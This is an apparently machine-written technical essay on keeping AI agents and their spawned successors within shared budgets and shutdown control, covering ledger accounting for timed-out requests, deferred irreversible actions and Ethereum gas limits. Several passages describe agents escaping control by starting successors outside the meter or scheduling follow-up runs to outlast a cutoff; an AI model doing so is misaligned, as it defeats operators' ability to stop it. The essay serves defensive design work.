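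An overall deadline may not help much. If each run takes a minute and all the children in a generation run at the same time, the first run and its ten generations of descendants finish in eleven minutes. Allowing at most 100 runs at once would stretch this to about 15 hours but wouldn't change the total number of steps.

A limit on the number of generations does give a finite total, provided that the number of children per run is also limited. With at most b children per run and d generations after the first, there are at most

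(b<sup>d+1</sup> − 1) / (b − 1)

runs, for b greater than 1. The step limit alone restricts b only loosely. If starting a child takes one step, a run of 1,000 steps can start up to 1,000 children, and the tenth generation could contain 10<sup>30</sup> runs.

If there is no limit on generations, an operator could show that the whole tree of runs ends by showing that every chain of descendants in it ends. This follows from König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree in which every run has finitely many children must contain an infinite chain. But a chain can carry out any computation in instalments, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether all its chains end.

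### One budget for all the runs

A shared budget avoids the problem by making all the runs draw on the same allowance. Let B be the allowance, and suppose that a meter outside the agent charges every run at least c when it starts. If n runs have started, they have together used at least nc. The meter never lets the total exceed B, so nc ≤ B, and therefore

n ≤ B / c.

If each run deducts at least 100 steps from a shared budget of 1,000,000 steps, there can be at most 10,000 runs, whether they form a chain or a tree. The formula is the same as the earlier bound on the steps of a single run, but here it counts runs.

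In the example with three children per run, suppose each run uses 1,000 steps of the budget, including the steps deducted for starting it. The budget then covers exactly 1,000 runs. The first run and the next five generations take up 364 of them, and the remaining 636 are in the sixth generation, which would have had 729 runs without the limit.

If the meter also counts every later step, the total number of steps can't exceed B. The whole tree then ends, provided that each step has its own time limit.

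The proof depends on four conditions, and without any one of them the number of runs can become unlimited:

- **The meter charges every child.** Suppose it charges for children that start at once but not for jobs scheduled for the next day. A run can then schedule its successor for free, and if the meter also gives each scheduled job a new budget, the chain can continue forever.
- **The charge has a positive minimum.** If the first run costs half the budget, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, the total never reaches B, however many runs there are. Rounding can have a similar effect. If a run costs a tenth of a cent and the meter rounds this down to zero, the run is free.
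- **Nobody refills the budget.** A daily allowance of 1,000,000 steps permits 10,000 runs a day, or 3.65 million a year, and sets no limit on the total over time. A chain can save its state when the allowance runs out and continue the next day. Whether it ever ends is then undecidable again.
- **Nothing runs outside the meter.** An agent with access to a cloud account could use a few metered steps to start a program on another server. If the meter can't charge that program, it can run forever and start as many others as it likes.

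The meter also has to check the balance and deduct the charge in a single operation. Otherwise two runs could both read a balance of 100 steps, and each could use all 100.

This is harder if nobody knows in advance how much of the budget an action will use. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that a model call's token count is usually available only after the call ends. A monitor can refuse the next call, but it can't stop the current one from going over budget. If 50 runs make calls at the same time, each using up to 8,000 tokens, together they could exceed the budget by almost 400,000 tokens.

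The meter can prevent this if the maximum number of tokens each call can use is known. It reserves that maximum before the call and afterward returns whatever the call didn't use, apart from the minimum charge. This doesn't count as a refill, because the returned tokens were never used. But returning tokens after a call timed out would break the proof if the call was still running and using resources.

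### Dividing the budget among agents

Ye and Tan propose a contract for each agent that sets its task, its resource limits and its deadline. For a group of agents, they state a conservation law:

Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub><sup>(r)</sup> ≤ B<sup>(r)</sup> for every resource r.

Here c<sub>j</sub><sup>(r)</sup> is the amount of resource r that agent j uses, and B<sup>(r)</sup> is the budget for the whole group. Tokens, web searches and money each have their own budget, so an agent can't make up for too many searches by using fewer tokens. Ye and Tan also tested the law in experiments with AI agents.

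They suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget as a reserve and dividing the rest among the agents, either equally or according to the expected difficulty of their tasks. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three agents, an equal split gives each agent 30,000. If one finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 go back to a common pool, which holds 22,000 including the reserve. The agents can still use no more than 100,000 in total.

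An agent may also issue contracts to agents of its own. For this case Ye and Tan give the rule

Σ R<sub>i</sub> ≤ R<sub>parent</sub>,

which means that the children's budgets together can't exceed the parent's. This rule isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't subtract what the parent has already spent. A parent with 100,000 tokens could use 60,000 and still give a child a budget of 100,000. If the child did the same, and so on, a chain of 20 agents could use 1.2 million tokens. The conservation law rules this out because it counts the use of every agent, including the parents.

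A stricter local rule makes the law hold automatically. Let b<sub>i</sub> be the budget of run i, and s<sub>i</sub> what it spends itself. Require that

s<sub>i</sub> + (the budgets it gives to its children) ≤ b<sub>i</sub>.

Now add up this inequality for all the runs that have started. Every budget except that of the first run appears on both sides, once as something a parent gave away and once as the child's own budget. These terms cancel, which leaves

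Σ s<sub>i</sub> ≤ B.

Each parent therefore only has to track its own use and the budgets of its direct children to keep the total within B. The software has to enforce this rule, since a parent that could issue budgets freely would break it. Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation, uses a similar method when one program calls another.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) sets six limits at the start of a session, including limits on computing cost, irreversible effects and the depth of delegation. A child's limits cannot be higher than its parent's, and the child starts with its parent's consumption already counted against it. Muruaga uses these rules to prove that a child can never reach more resources than its parent could, where each resource carries a score for the damage it could cause.

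That theorem compares a child with its parent but doesn't limit what several children do together. Suppose a parent has a limit of $10 and has spent $4. If three children each keep a separate count that starts at $4, each can spend another $6, and the total comes to $22. The children need a shared count to keep the total within $10.

Many agent frameworks limit only the individual run. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all of them had iteration limits and timeouts, but none had a conservation law for delegated work. Anthropic's session cap is closer to a shared budget, but it covers only one session.

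### Threads with a limited number of turns

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for threads, which are parts of a program that take turns running and share some of its variables. In *Context-Bounded Analysis For Concurrent Programs With Dynamic Creation of Threads* (2011), Atig, Bouajjani and Qadeer allow any number of threads but limit how often each one can be interrupted and resumed. They prove that an algorithm can then decide whether the program ever reaches a given bad state, even if the threads use recursion. For threads with finitely many states, the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. In *The complexity of bounded context switching with dynamic thread creation* (2020), Baumann, Majumdar and colleagues show that for recursive threads it is complete for 2EXPSPACE, which allows a doubly exponential amount,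 for every fixed limit of at least one interruption per thread. Without such a limit, the problem is undecidable. In *Context-Bounded Verification of Liveness Properties for Multithreaded Shared-Memory Programs* (2020), the same researchers prove that deciding whether the whole program always ends is also 2EXPSPACE-complete under these limits. This question remains decidable if the scheduler must eventually give every waiting thread a turn, but the computing resources needed then grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

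These results don't contradict the undecidability of chains of runs, because the state that threads share has only finitely many possible values, while the runs in a chain share storage that can grow without limit. A thread may have unlimited memory of its own, but it can pass only a limited amount of information to the others in each turn, and its memory disappears when it ends. The thread results could apply to agents that leave each other only a short status code, if their other behaviour also fits the model, but not to agents that leave files of unlimited length.

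Even when the question is decidable, answering it may be impractical. If checking a program of size n took 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> memory cells, a program of size 10 would need about 10<sup>308</sup>. We also couldn't tell from a positive answer how many threads the program will create before it ends.

In a small example from Baumann and colleagues, one thread restarts itself as long as a shared bit is 1, and another sets the bit to 0. The program ends once the second thread has run, but until then the first can restart any number of times. A shared budget would limit the number of restarts even if the second thread never ran.

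### Shutdown that reaches successors

Besides setting a budget, an operator may want to be able to stop an agent and everything it has started. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The definition also requires the agent to preserve their ability to do so when it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, and to create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

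Soares and colleagues study this with a model in which an agent maximizes a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, and the programmers have a shutdown button. One of their five requirements is that U should give the agent a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. The other four are that U should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent the press, give it no reason to cause the press, and otherwise have it pursue its normal task. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five.

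A cutoff on the parent doesn't meet the requirement about successors, because it stops only the parent. A child that started at step 3 can still be running after the parent stops at step 1,000. A job the parent scheduled for the next day hasn't started at the cutoff, so there is no process to stop. Giving each child its own cutoff isn't enough either, because a child can start another run before it reaches its limit. The child also might not respond to a command to stop before that limit.

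The cutoff may even give the parent a reason to create a successor. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent can satisfy almost any utility function better by continuing to operate. A parent that has to stop at step 1,000 may score higher by creating a successor that can continue the work. An agent that doesn't value its own survival might still schedule a follow-up run if it is instructed to make sure that a task gets finished.

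A designer could respond by subtracting points from the agent's score whenever it creates an agent without a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject such penalties as a general solution because the agent would still have a reason to look for actions the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a rule against creating "agents" might not cover a scheduled script that calls a language model.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Nayebi, claims that its proposal meets all five requirements. The proposal uses five separate objectives and ranks deference to humans and access to the off switch above the agent's ordinary task. Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety violation, including for agents that create other agents. The bound depends on the agent having learned these objectives, and planning according to them, with only small errors. If an attacker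 can modify the agent arbitrarily, whether it will ever violate the requirements is undecidable, but under Nayebi's assumptions a checker can certify safety over a fixed number of steps.

A shared meter can provide part of what Soares and colleagues ask for without relying on the agent's objectives. If the operator sets the remaining budget to zero and nobody refills it, the meter rejects every further charge. No new child can start, and every existing run, including successors the operator doesn't know about, has to stop at its next charged step. But the meter can't stop a program that runs outside it or recall a payment a run has already sent.

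## Proofs about actions still in progress when time runs out

A cutoff stops an agent's own steps, but not a request that has already been sent to another computer. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to transfer $100 and reaches its limit before an answer arrives. The service may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have made the transfer and sent an answer that got lost. The controller, the software that manages the agent's budget, has to decide whether to count the $100 as spent without information about which of these happened.

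### Why waiting longer does not help

We can compare three possible histories of the same request. In each, the controller sends it at 12:00 and gives up at 12:01.

1. The network loses the request, and the service never sees it.
2. The request is slow to arrive, and the service makes the transfer at 12:05.
3. The service makes the transfer at once, but the network loses the answer.

In all three histories, the controller's records at 12:01 show only that it sent a request and received nothing. Any rule for what to do next can use only those records, so it leads to the same decision each time. Returning the $100 to the budget is right only in the first history, but counting it as permanently spent is wrong in that history. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the controller would return the money with the same probability in every history.

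Waiting an hour doesn't help either, because the slow request could arrive after two hours. A deadline would work only if the network and the service guaranteed a maximum delay, and the internet doesn't guarantee one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this argument to show that a timeout never proves that a refund is safe.

The controller could query the service about the transfer, but that query can get lost too. Even if the service reports no record of the transfer, the original request may still be on its way. The controller needs confirmation that the service hasn't accepted the request and will reject it from now on.

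### Three payments on a budget of two

Zhu and Wang give an example of what a refund after a timeout can do. A user allows a coordinating agent to make two payments, and the coordinator gives workers A and B one unit of this budget each.

| Event | Units A can spend | Units B can spend | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator divides the budget | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B makes a payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
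| A sends a payment request and gets no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The controller refunds A's unit, which then goes to B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B makes another payment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A's payment goes through after all | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The units given to the workers never add up to more than two, so the sequence satisfies the allocation rule in *Agent Contracts*. But the refund refilled a budget that A's request was still using. If B's second payment had also timed out, the controller could have refunded the same unit again, and the overspending could have continued, since each such refund allows one more payment.

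### Charging for uncertain payments

The remedy is to keep counting a request against the budget until there is proof of what happened to it. In Zhu and Wang's system, every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six categories.

| Category | What has happened to the unit |
|---|---|
| Available (A) | An agent can still spend it |
| In transit (T) | It is on its way from one agent to another |
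| Reserved (R) | It belongs to a request that has certainly not left yet |
| Quarantined (Q) | It belongs to a request that may have left, with an unknown outcome |
| Committed (C) | It paid for an action that a receipt confirms |
| Forfeited (F) | The operator has given up on finding out, and nobody can use it again |

If B is the whole budget, the first conservation equation is

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B.

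In the example, B's first payment has used one unit and A's unanswered request holds the other, so C = 1, Q = 1 and everything else is 0. Worker B has nothing left to spend. If A's payment goes through, its unit moves from Q to C. If the service proves that the payment will never go through, the unit becomes available again.

This equation can hold even when the agents overspend. After the unsafe refund, the ledger shows one committed and one available unit, which still add up to two. When A's payment goes through later, no unit in the ledger corresponds to it. The second equation therefore links the ledger to the actions that really took place:

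∀ι ∈ Obs, ∃! o : Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B.

Here Obs is the set of actions that have taken place, and ι is one of them. The equation requires exactly one recorded request o to cover each action, meaning that the request's units are quarantined, committed or forfeited. One request can't cover two actions. Exposure is the actual cost of all confirmed actions plus the maximum cost of all uncertain ones.

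Suppose an agent has a budget of $500. It has receipts for $300 and is waiting for an answer to a purchase request that may cost up to $120. Its exposure is $420, so it can spend another $80. If a receipt then shows that the purchase cost $90, the remaining $30 becomes available again. If the cutoff comes before the receipt, the operator knows that the agent has spent between $300 and $420.

The ledger has to move units into quarantine before the request leaves. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the units stay in quarantine even though the request never left. The opposite order would be worse, because a crash after sending could leave a payment that no unit covers. Separating reserved from quarantined units also helps after a crash, because the controller can release the reserved units itself. Its records prove that the requests for those units never left.

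The controller needs a signed certificate from the receiving side before it can release a quarantined unit. The certificate must state that the service never accepted the request and will refuse it in future. The service makes this possible by setting up a fence, a rule that rejects requests with an outdated version number. A fence does not cancel a request the service accepted earlier.

### What the proof assumes and what the tests covered

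Zhu and Wang's proofs rest on nine assumptions. Three concern the ledger: nobody can forge a budget, each change is saved completely or not at all, and each decision about a unit happens only once. Four concern the receiving system, which must correctly identify what each request will do, recognize repeated and outdated requests, enforce a maximum cost, and provide truthful evidence of the outcome. The last two are that the connecting software preserves all the identifying details and that the agent has no other way to act.

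Zhu and Wang acknowledge that these are substantial assumptions. If a service issues receipts but can't prove that it didn't act, some units may stay in quarantine forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can balance, but that doesn't show whether real payments match it. An agent could also tie up its whole budget in requests that never get an answer, which would keep it within the budget but stop the work.

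They also prove that agents who lose contact with each other can't safely share an unassigned unit. Suppose one unit is left when the connection between A and B fails, and each must be able to approve a payment on its own. A can't tell whether B has received a payment request, so it has to approve any request it receives. B is in the same position, so if both receive requests, they make two payments with one unit. The coordinator can prevent this by assigning the unit to one of them beforehand. Otherwise the unit must stay unused until the connection returns.

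Zhu and Wang proved these results by hand and checked small versions by computer. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, found no violation among the 16,592 states of a system with two units and two workers. When they let a timeout trigger a refund, the checker found a short sequence of steps that led to an unsafe refund. They also built a prototype from two programs with separate databases. They ran ten test cases on it and killed a program nine times at critical moments. A separate checking program found no violation, and it detected the error in a version that gave refunds after timeouts.

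The tests used no language model or real payment provider. The prototype didn't transfer units between databases, so only the small models covered such transfers. The results therefore support the accounting rules but don't show how often real services could meet the assumptions.

### Repeating requests and letting permissions expire

Engineers dealt with lost answers long before AI agents existed. One common tool is a request identifier, a unique number that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the number with the result. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of acting again. A request that is harmless to repeat is called idempotent.

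With an identifier, the controller can send an unanswered request again. The second copy makes the payment if the first got lost, and only fetches the answer if the first succeeded. The customer who paid ten times because a task restarted under larger and larger limits would also pay only once if all ten attempts used the same identifier. But the identifier has to survive the restart, because an agent that creates a new one for each attempt will pay each time.

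Repeating a request resolves the uncertainty by making sure the action happens, which doesn't help an operator who stopped the run to prevent the payment. Identifiers don't enforce a budget either. In the example with two workers, the three payments have different identifiers, so the service would accept them all.

The service also has to perform the action and save the identifier as a single operation. This is difficult for physical actions. Suppose a laboratory robot adds 5 millilitres of acid to a flask and loses power before it saves the identifier. When it restarts, its records don't show whether it has added the acid, and repeating the command could double the dose. A command such as "move the arm to position 40" is easier because the robot can repeat it without changing the result. For messages, an identifier prevents a second copy only if the mail service checks the identifier, and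 it can't recall the first copy.

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. If worker A stops responding, the controller can wait for A's lease to expire and give the job to B. But as Zhu and Wang point out, expiry doesn't undo a request that A has already sent. If A's clock is slow, A may also send another request after its lease has ended. A fence can stop that later request if the service checks the fence, but an email that left earlier still arrives, and whoever received a confidential file can keep it.

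Leases can be useful for physical actions that continue over time. For example, a pump might run only while it keeps receiving permission, so it stops soon after the controller does. But it may already have pumped liquid into the wrong tank.

### Undoing actions afterwards

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced sagas in 1987 to handle long-running database work. A saga divides a job into steps T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>, with a compensation C<sub>i</sub> for each step that may need undoing. If the job fails after the third step, the system runs C<sub>3</sub>, then C<sub>2</sub>, then C<sub>1</sub>. In a holiday booking, for example, the compensation for reserving a hotel room is cancelling the reservation.

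A compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. The hotel may charge a fee, and another guest may have gone elsewhere while the room was unavailable. Zhu and Wang note that a refund for a duplicate purchase can fail or cost money, and that the purchase may have exceeded the budget even if the refund succeeds. They therefore treat a compensation as another action that needs its own authorization and budget. Some actions have no real compensation. An agent that emails a patient's records to the wrong person can apologize and ask the recipient to delete them, but it can't undo the disclosure.

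A cutoff makes compensation harder because an agent that has used its whole budget has none left for undoing its actions. The agent may also not know what it has to undo. Suppose its request to book a room is delayed and its cancellation arrives first. The hotel replies that no such booking exists. Then the original request arrives, and the customer has a room that the agent believes it has cancelled. To prevent this, the hotel has to record the cancellation and refuse the late booking, much like a service with a fence.

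### Holding actions back

Software can delay an action until the rest of the task has succeeded, instead of undoing it if the task fails. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents. The system sits between an agent and its tools and treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone or delayed.

In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately so that the agent gets real answers from the companies. It holds the email in a queue and returns a notice saying so. Once the task is complete, Atomix closes its list of actions, checks that all earlier work on the same bookings has finished, and then sends the email. If the task fails, Atomix deletes the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

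Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with an email that should not go out because the task had failed. They tried each method 500 times, 100 times for each of five causes of failure, including a timeout.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved state | 200 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

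When the cause was a timeout, every method in the table except correctly configured Atomix sent the email every time. Two other methods that held emails back also made no mistakes, so the result supports delaying irreversible actions rather than Atomix in particular. All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of the missing answer. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, and 10% of its tool calls failed after the tool had acted but before the answer came back. The agent completed 63% of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 30% without protection. It completed 57% when it restarted from a saved state, but with so few tasks, the difference between that and Atomix could easily be due to chance.

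Atomix depends on correct descriptions of each tool. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave some actions the wrong class, 17 irreversible actions got past Atomix in 200 trials. The guarantee also doesn't cover a service that acts before Atomix has recorded the call. Their prototype runs as a single process, and they don't claim it would prevent every duplicate action in a system spread over several computers.

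If a task ends with two irreversible messages, Atomix has to send one after the other, so the first may go out and the second may fail, leaving the task half finished. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software in the middle can prevent this unless the receiving services cooperate. If a timeout occurs during the final sending, the controller again can't tell whether the message arrived.

Some actions can't wait until the end of the task. An agent that needs a supplier's reply before it can continue has to send its question first. A web search looks harmless but can disclose information, such as a patient's name and diagnosis in the search terms. A robot can't delay adding a chemical until the experiment is over if its next step depends on the reaction. In these cases the controller can check the action before it happens, but it can't wait to see whether the rest of the task succeeds.

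### Tasks that stop halfway

Even if every answer arrives, a cutoff can come at a bad moment. Suppose an agent has a limit of 15 steps and has to book a hotel, a car and a flight, each of which takes six steps. It books the hotel and the car in 12 steps and is cut off halfway through booking the flight. The customer has to pay for a hotel and a car but has no way of getting there, which is worse than if the agent had never started.

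Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that the usual concept of a computer process ignores the value of letting the process continue. Limits come from outside, and termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". A step counter stops the agent after 15 steps, whether it is between holidays or in the middle of one.

Ethereum can undo all of a transaction's changes to its own records if the transaction runs out of its allowance, but the hotel, the car company and the airline keep separate records. The controller can instead reserve part of the budget for an orderly stop. Before each booking, it checks that

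remaining budget ≥ maximum cost of this booking + maximum cost of cancelling every booking so far, including this one.

If this condition holds before every booking, the agent always has enough steps left to cancel what it has booked. Suppose a booking takes at most six steps and a cancellation at most four. With a limit of 15, the controller allows the hotel booking, which needs 6 + 4 = 10 steps. If the booking uses all six of its steps, nine remain. Booking the car and then cancelling both reservations could take 6 + 8 = 14, so the controller refuses the car booking and uses four steps to cancel the hotel.

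The controller could also have done this calculation before the first booking. Three bookings and three cancellations take at most 18 + 12 = 30 steps, so a limit of 30 is enough. With a limit of 15, the bookings alone may not fit, so it is better not to start.

A reserve can prevent tasks that would have succeeded. With a limit of 29 steps, the agent could make all three bookings in 18. But after booking the hotel and the car, it has 17 steps left, and the rule requires 6 + 12 = 18 before it can book the flight. The controller therefore abandons a holiday that would have fitted within the limit. An operator might accept a smaller reserve if cancellations are cheap or failures are rare.

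The system has to enforce the reserve as a limit and let only cancellations draw on it. When the agent can't cancel a booking, the reserve has to cover finishing the task instead. For example, after paying for a non-refundable flight, the agent needs enough budget left to book the hotel and the car.

Changing the order of the steps can reduce the reserve. If all three companies offer provisional bookings that expire unless confirmed, the agent can obtain all three before confirming any. A cutoff during this first stage does little harm, because the bookings will expire. Before the agent confirms the first booking, the controller needs to check only that enough steps remain to confirm all three.

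All of these calculations assume that the company answers. If the hotel's server is down, the agent can use up its reserve repeating the cancellation request without getting confirmation that it worked. The controller should therefore save the booking numbers, the request identifiers and a list of unanswered requests before the final cutoff, so that a person or a later run can find out what happened.

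## Experience with limits in operating systems and blockchains

Ethereum and Linux both run programs that nobody has checked in advance, and both use limits to control them. Ethereum's designers offered their limit as an answer to the halting problem, which makes it the closest practical test of the wrapper proof.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. It stores balances in a currency called ether, as well as programs called smart contracts, which anyone can publish and call. Every computer that verifies the ledger must run these programs, so one endless loop could hold up the whole network. Since no test can find every such loop beforehand, the designers made users pay for each step.

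### How gas works

The unit of payment is gas. Every operation has a price in gas, and operations that need more computing or storage cost more. To run a contract, a user sends a transaction that sets a maximum amount of gas and a price in ether per unit. In the original design, the network then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the maximum fee from the user's account, or rejects the transaction if the balance is too low.
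2. It deducts gas for the size of the transaction.
3. It runs the contract and deducts the price of each operation.
4. If the contract finishes, the network keeps its changes and refunds the unused gas.
5. If the gas runs out first, the network reverses all the contract's changes but keeps the whole fee.

Suppose a user allows 2,000 units at 0.001 ether each. The transaction is 170 bytes long and costs 850 units, at 5 per byte. The contract uses another 187, so 963 remain and the user gets 0.963 ether back. If the contract had looped forever, the user would have lost the full 2 ether and the ledger would otherwise be unchanged.

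The reversal makes it safe to stop a contract halfway. If a contract pays out a customer's balance and then sets the balance to zero, an attacker could supply enough gas for the first step but not the second, hoping to keep both the payment and the balance. The network would reverse the payment, and the attacker would lose only the fee.

The user still has to choose the limit. The Ethereum Foundation's *The Latest EVM* (2014) names this as the main weakness of the approach, because the sender has to estimate in advance how long the contract will run, and a contract can still loop until it has used all the gas.

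The limit would still have been necessary if loops had been banned. In a series of 51 contracts without loops, where each contract calls the next one twice, the last one runs 2<sup>50</sup> times, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

### Gas for nested calls

When one contract calls another, the gas for the call comes out of the caller's allowance. If a contract has 1,000 units, uses 600 and calls a second contract that uses 300, it has 100 left. All the calls in a transaction therefore share one limit.

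If the second contract runs out of gas, the network reverses its changes and those of any contracts it called. The first contract can carry on, provided that it has some gas left. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, a proposal that Ethereum adopted that year, introduced a rule that guarantees this. A caller with N units available can pass on at most

N − ⌊N/64⌋,

or about 63/64 of them. With 1,000,000 units, it can pass on 984,375 and keeps 15,625. If every contract in a chain passes on the maximum, and we ignore all other costs, the amount available after 340 nested calls is

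1,000,000 × (63/64)<sup>340</sup> ≈ 4,700.

The charge for each call, which the same proposal raised from 40 to 700 units, ends the chain. The fraction alone would not, because N/64 rounds down to zero once fewer than 64 units remain, and the caller can then pass on everything. With the 700-unit charge, 1,000,000 units cover only about 200 nested calls. Buterin estimated that the new rules would limit nesting to about 340 calls in practice.

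*A Survey of Attacks on Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Atzei et al., 2017) describes how attackers could exploit the previous limit, a fixed depth of 1,024 calls. The attacker's contract calls itself until the chain of calls is almost at its maximum depth, and then calls the victim. The victim's next call, perhaps a payment to a customer, exceeds the limit and fails. If the victim's code doesn't check for failure, it continues as if the call had succeeded.

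Depth also matters for memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* gives the price of L chunks of 32 bytes within one call as

⌊L²/512⌋ + 3L.

The squared term raises the charge steeply for large amounts, but each nested call starts again at the low rate. A single call that uses 10,000 chunks is charged 225,312 units, while ten nested calls that use 1,000 chunks each are charged 49,530 together. The charge therefore has to be combined with a limit on nesting. The Foundation's note describes this combination as reasonably effective but too hard on ordinary users and too lenient on attackers.

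### When a cutoff reverses only the last step

A caller that continues after a failed call also keeps any changes made before the failure. This contributed to Ethereum's best-known theft, the June 2016 attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund had raised about $150 million, and the attacker took control of about $60 million.

Atzei and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified contract whose withdrawal function sends the money before reducing the customer's balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract also runs some of that contract's code, and the attacker's code calls the withdrawal function again. The balance hasn't changed yet, so the fund pays again. This repeats until the money is gone, the calls reach their maximum depth or the gas runs out. If the gas runs out, the network reverses only the innermost call, which failed. The earlier payments stand,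 and the attacker can start again with a new transaction.

The gas limit worked as designed, but it limited how long each transaction could run, not the amount stolen. Ethereum's users cancelled the theft with a hard fork, a change to the rules that every participant has to adopt. Some refused and continued the old ledger as a separate blockchain.

### Contracts that outgrow their limit

Gas limits also created a fault that unlimited programs don't have. GovernMental was a contract that ran an openly declared Ponzi scheme, in which the last person to pay in would win the pot if nobody else joined for 12 hours. To pay the winner, the contract also had to clear its list of participants by setting every entry to zero. Atzei and colleagues report that the list grew so long that clearing it needed more gas than the network allowed for any transaction. Every attempt ran out of gas and the network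 reversed it. About 1,100 ether stayed locked in the contract until the network raised its gas limit.

The contract failed without an attacker, and a higher fee wouldn't have helped. It had worked while the list was short, so a test with a few participants would not have revealed the fault.

In *MadMax*, Grech, Kong and colleagues (2018) searched for faults of this kind in every contract on Ethereum as of April 9, 2018. Many of the 6.33 million contracts were copies, leaving about 91,800 distinct programs. The team's tool, also called MadMax, reconstructs loops and lists from the compiled code and looks for three patterns.

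| Fault | What goes wrong | Contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded loop | Users can lengthen a list until processing it costs more gas than the limit | 4.1% |
| Counter overflow | A small counter returns to zero before it reaches the end of the list, so the loop never ends | 1.2% |
| Blocked payment | One recipient makes its own payment fail, which aborts the payments to everyone else | 0.12% |

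The flagged contracts held 7.07 million ether, worth about $2.8 billion at the time, but this total is not an estimate of losses. Grech and colleagues checked 13 contracts by hand and confirmed 13 of the 16 warnings (81%). However, they could choose only from contracts with published source code, and the ones they checked held very little ether. They also note that a fault may not lock all of a contract's money. An attack can be expensive, because adding an entry to a list costs roughly ten times as much gas as processing one more entry in a loop.

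Later work suggests that attackers rarely used such faults. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, Perez and Livshits (2019) combined data from six projects, including MadMax, and searched more than 20 million transactions for signs of exploitation. Of the 23,327 flagged contracts, 463 (about 2%) may have been exploited. At most 8,487 ether was involved, or 0.27% of what the flagged contracts held. They explain that most of the money was in a few contracts whose reported faults were false alarms or impossible to exploit in practice. The totals cover six types of fault, so they don't show how often gas problems alone were exploited.

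Perez and Livshits also cast doubt on MadMax's total. The data they received from its developers contained 6,039 flagged contracts holding about 1.11 million ether, less than a sixth of the published amount. They found mismatches with most of the projects and suspect that developers had improved their tools or left out duplicate contracts. *Gas Gauge* (2021), which presents a tool for finding and repairing loops that run out of gas, still describes the fault as pervasive.

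One known repair is to process the list in instalments. Grech and colleagues give an example of a bank that pays 5% interest to every account:

```
load the saved position
while accounts remain and more than 100,000 gas is left:
    add 5% to the account at this position
    move to the next account
save the position, or 0 if every account is done
```

A contract can pay interest to its customers in instalments, with each transaction paying some of them and stopping while it still has enough gas to save its position. Researchers found that few contracts used this pattern correctly. The network can reverse only the current transaction, not earlier instalments. Between two instalments, some customers have received their interest and others haven't, so a customer who moves money from one account to another might receive interest twice. Instalments also don't solve the problem of blocked payments,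 since the next transaction resumes at the same recipient and fails again.

### Prices that don't match the work

A gas limit restricts computing time only if the prices reflect how long operations take. In 2016 attackers found operations that were priced much too low. Looking up the size of another contract's code cost 20 units of gas, although the computer might have to search its disk for the answer. The Ethereum Foundation's *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* quotes a study in which researchers replayed the attacks. The malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds each, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction, yet all stayed within their gas limits.

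Buterin's proposal raised the price of that lookup from 20 units to 700 and the price of deleting a contract from zero to 5,000. The Foundation's note later called the 2016 increases too small and proposed roughly tripling the prices again. In the code of a current Ethereum program on Docs.rs, the first access to an account costs 2,600 units and later ones cost 100.

Engineers are still correcting the gas costs of individual operations. In *EVM resources and gas costs*, Silva (2025) found that ordinary computing operations could be cheaper, while some built-in functions had to become more expensive. In *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (January 2026), Silva used new speed measurements to select which operations should cost more.

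Raising the amount of gas an operation requires can break contracts that worked before. If a transaction may use 10 million units of gas and each list entry takes 5,000, a loop can process 2,000 entries. If the amount per entry doubles, the same loop fails on any list longer than 1,000. When Ethereum planned further increases, the security company Dedaub warned in *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* that some existing contracts would stop working and that attackers would need less money to make a list too long to process.

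An agent's step counter has the same weakness, because its steps vary so much in length.

### Why the reversal works inside the ledger

A smart contract can change only the ledger. It can move ether, store data and call other contracts, but it can't send an email or contact a bank. Slides from a Stanford course explain that the other computers on the network verify a block, a batch of new entries, by repeating all its transactions. They must all get the same result, so a contract can't depend on a website that might return different data to each of them.

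The reversal also happens before anybody relies on the changes. A transaction's changes are provisional while it runs, and the network adds them to the ledger only if the transaction succeeds. Reversing them means discarding numbers that no other transaction has used yet.

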